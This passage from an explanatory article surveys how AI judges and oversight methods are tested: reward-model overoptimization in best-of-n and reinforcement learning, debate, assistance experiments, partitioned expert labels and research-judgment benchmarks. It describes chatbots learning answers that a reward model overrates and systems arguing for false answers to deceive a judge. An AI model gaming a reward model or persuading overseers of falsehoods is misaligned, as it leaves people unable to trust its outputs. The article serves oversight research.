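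Retraining gives clearer evidence that outdated training matters. In all nine comparisons, judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on newer answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, both the drops (0.1 to 1.8 points) and the gains from retraining (1.3 to 4.4 points) were smaller.

New questions caused a larger drop in performance. In 17 of 18 comparisons on the maths problems, judges did better on fresh answers to problems from their training than on answers to new problems. The average difference was 4.9 points and the largest was 10.2. Before training, the models did almost equally well on both sets of problems, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. A test that withholds answers but reuses the questions would therefore overstate how well a judge handles new problems. For the same reason, a hospital should put all of a patient's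 X-rays in either the training set or the test set.

### Optimising against an imitation model

The cases may also change because someone uses the imitation model to choose them. For example, developers train chatbots to get high scores from reward models, which imitate people's preferences between answers. A chatbot may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human expert, because running the experiment with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models to imitate its choices on 90,000 of the pairs and held out the other 10,000 for testing. They then used a proxy's scores to select answers and scored those answers with the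 gold model.

In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers become less typical of what the language model usually writes. The KL divergence measures how far they have moved:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this number, and an average answer has a gold score of zero, the gold score of the chosen answers closely follows the curve

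gold score = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself instead of selecting from its answers, the curve is

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the training method, the proxy's size and the amount of data. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

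| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers here gives a worse result than choosing from ten, although the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

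Random errors in the proxy would not produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers whose proxy score is two points higher would then raise the gold score by one point on average. A fall suggests instead that some unusual kinds of answer get high proxy scores and low gold scores.

A held-out test can easily miss answers that the proxy badly overrates, because they are rare in ordinary output. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that the proxy scores above everything else and the gold model scores very low. About two of the 20,000 answers in 10,000 held-out comparisons would contain the trick. Even if the proxy got both comparisons wrong, its measured accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. But a batch of 60,000 answers would contain about six with the trick, and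 the proxy would almost certainly pick one of them.

The held-out test may still help a developer choose between proxies. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out error hold up equally well when someone optimises against them. However, the test doesn't show at what point in the optimisation the gold score will start to fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods. The study replaced the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer, so the curve may partly describe GPT-4's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but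 found no explicit formula for its effect. A developer with 5,000 human comparisons therefore has no formula for calculating how far it is safe to optimise.

The gold model also came from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so a proxy may have imitated it more closely than it could imitate people. The fall might begin sooner with human experts.

### Helping a judge who knows less

Later sandwiching experiments have tested more rigorously whether assistance helps. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions while talking to GPT-4, and told them that the model was usually right but not always. GPT-4 answers 75% of the questions correctly on its own, so anyone who simply copied its answers would have got the same score.

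Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy on questions where GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and half also got its advice on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. If people usually search for support for an answer they have already seen, more time for research won't necessarily make them better auditors.

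Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of such methods. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI system says. If the system is usually honest, the judge will be very accurate without overseeing anything. They propose measuring how much better an honest system does than a dishonest one:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

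Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. The calculation requires known answers because the tester has to instruct the system to argue for the false one. It also assumes that a system following such instructions behaves like one that really is dishonest.

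Debate also gives the judge an opponent's view. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate as a source of training labels. A strong model wrote and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers knew the right verdict for every solution but withheld it from the judge.

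Debate raised the judge's macro F1 by 14 to 16 points over hearing only the defence for three of five pairs of models, though one of those gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no detectable difference for the other two pairs. In the pairs that improved, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. This matters when the verdicts serve as training labels, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit, so a single critique would take less computation and work about as well.

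Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They suggest checking for both conditions before relying on debate. But they identified them from only five pairs, and the pairs that improved were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. Checking the first condition also requires problems with known answers.

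### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several can each rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose a model must choose between K diagnoses, each covered by a different specialist. For every patient, the tester picks a specialist at random and asks whether the illness is in that specialist's field. The tester gets an ordinary label if the answer is yes, but can rule out only that one diagnosis if the answer is no.

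Take the patients for whom the answer was no. If the model is right, it never chooses the diagnosis that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong diagnoses, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The share of patients for whom the model avoids the diagnosis the specialist ruled out, q, is therefore 1 − (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1). Rearranging gives:

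estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four diagnoses and q = 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Its variance with n such labels is

(accuracy + K − 2)(1 − accuracy) / n

With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary labels. With K possible diagnoses, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy times as many labels, which is about 3.9 times here and 12.4 times with ten diagnoses. Yin and colleagues also combined both kinds of label, and they tested their formulas on benchmarks with known answers.

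The method magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If each specialist wrongly rules out 10% of the patients whose illness is in their field, the estimate in the example falls from 70% to about 64%. The right answer must also be on the list. If a patient has an illness outside all four fields, every specialist will correctly rule out their own, and the formula will on average count the model's wrong diagnosis as one quarter right. The method can therefore help only when the experts have the necessary knowledge between them.

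### Planted flaws in research proposals

Judgment of research is harder to test because experts often disagree about which of two proposals is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers tended to agree. They estimate that a human researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. This test measures only how closely a model's judgments match those of the researchers.

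Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, avoid this by creating the flaw themselves. They start with an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and a language model makes a small change that undermines it, such as letting test data leak into training. The change affects about 2% of a typical proposal of about 1,050 words. A model is then given both versions and has to pick the sounder one. The original does not have to be perfect, since the change only has to make it worse.

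On 1,858 pairs of original and flawed proposals, Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both presentation orders 78% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 43% of the time, although it was right in 66% of single comparisons. Models often noticed the change but accepted it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed version because it described its method in more detail. They were considerably more accurate when told that one proposal contained a flaw.

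In practice, a reviewer usually gets one proposal and has nothing to compare it to. When models scored each proposal separately, Opus 5 gave the original a higher score than the altered version in 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse with separate scoring than with direct comparison.

Some of the failures probably come from faulty test items. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 items, and their results imply that about 86% of the full set contains a real and consequential flaw. Among the reviewed items that all three of the strongest models used for this comparison had failed, the share was only 66%. Ebadian and colleagues had also removed pairs that some models found easy, which lowers the scores. But real proposals can have several flaws at once, and they have no unaltered version for comparison. The results show that models miss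 certain flaws, but not how many they would miss in ordinary proposals.

### Scoring experiments by their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a model's research judgment by what its chosen experiments achieve. The model gets one of eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. It designs experiments, which a separate coding agent runs, and uses the results to decide what to try next. The model can see its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from a hidden set. Every model uses the same coding agent, so none gains an advantage by being a better programmer.

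Twenty-four experts also took part, with at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

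TasteVal can show that a model is better than the experts, which a test against expert preferences could not, but only because its problems have quick, clear scores. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version that hid the scoring method and gave no feedback. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores.

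Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, a weakness that is clear in the transcripts but only partly visible in the scores. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Skipping this check does little harm on a problem with reliable scores, but in messier research it could lead a model to report an improvement that was only luck.

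*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of their own ideas are worth trying. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on recent papers and ranked them, and a separate program attempted all of them. This avoids the problem of selective labels, where researchers learn the results only of the ideas they choose to pursue. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke could not show that this ranking did better than taking the experiment the model had written first. Other models judged which experiments were valuable, so mistakes shared by the models could affect the result.

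### Whether the stand-in cases are similar enough

All these experiments use cases that someone was able to answer, and these may differ from cases that nobody can answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, as with unsolved scientific questions. A tester can make the training cases progressively easier relative to the test cases and see whether accuracy falls. But even if accuracy holds steady across the range tested, it could still fall suddenly beyond that range.

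In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers raised the same doubt about research judgment, saying it is uncertain how well good judgment carries over from research with checkable results to research without them. The developer suspects that models would already be much better in general if improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark carried over well to others.

Bowkis and colleagues propose using research that people finished after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could give an AI system the notes and code from partway through a project, have it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with what the original team found. They could also train models on several easier tasks and see which training helps most on the finished projects. Older models would be useful even though they are weaker, because more research has appeared since their cutoff.

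It can be hard to show that a model has not already seen the results. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* describes a test based on finished safety papers, with a check for papers the models had memorised. A commenter pointed out that the check had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper released that December. The commenter doubted that the models had memorised any of the papers and was more worried about how few papers the test used.

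A published result may not be the right answer either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can predict the problems and methods in papers published after their training, but treats those papers only as a record of what researchers chose to do. A model whose ideas match none of them might have found a better direction. To check this, experts compared unmatched AI proposals with unmatched human papers without knowing which was which, and judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. This makes it less likely that the models' ideas were different but equally good, although this judgment again depends on expert opinion.

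Finished projects are also a selective sample, because researchers tend to abandon questions they cannot settle. A model could reach the right conclusion on every finished project and still fail on a question such as whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goal, if that question requires a kind of judgment that none of the projects needed.
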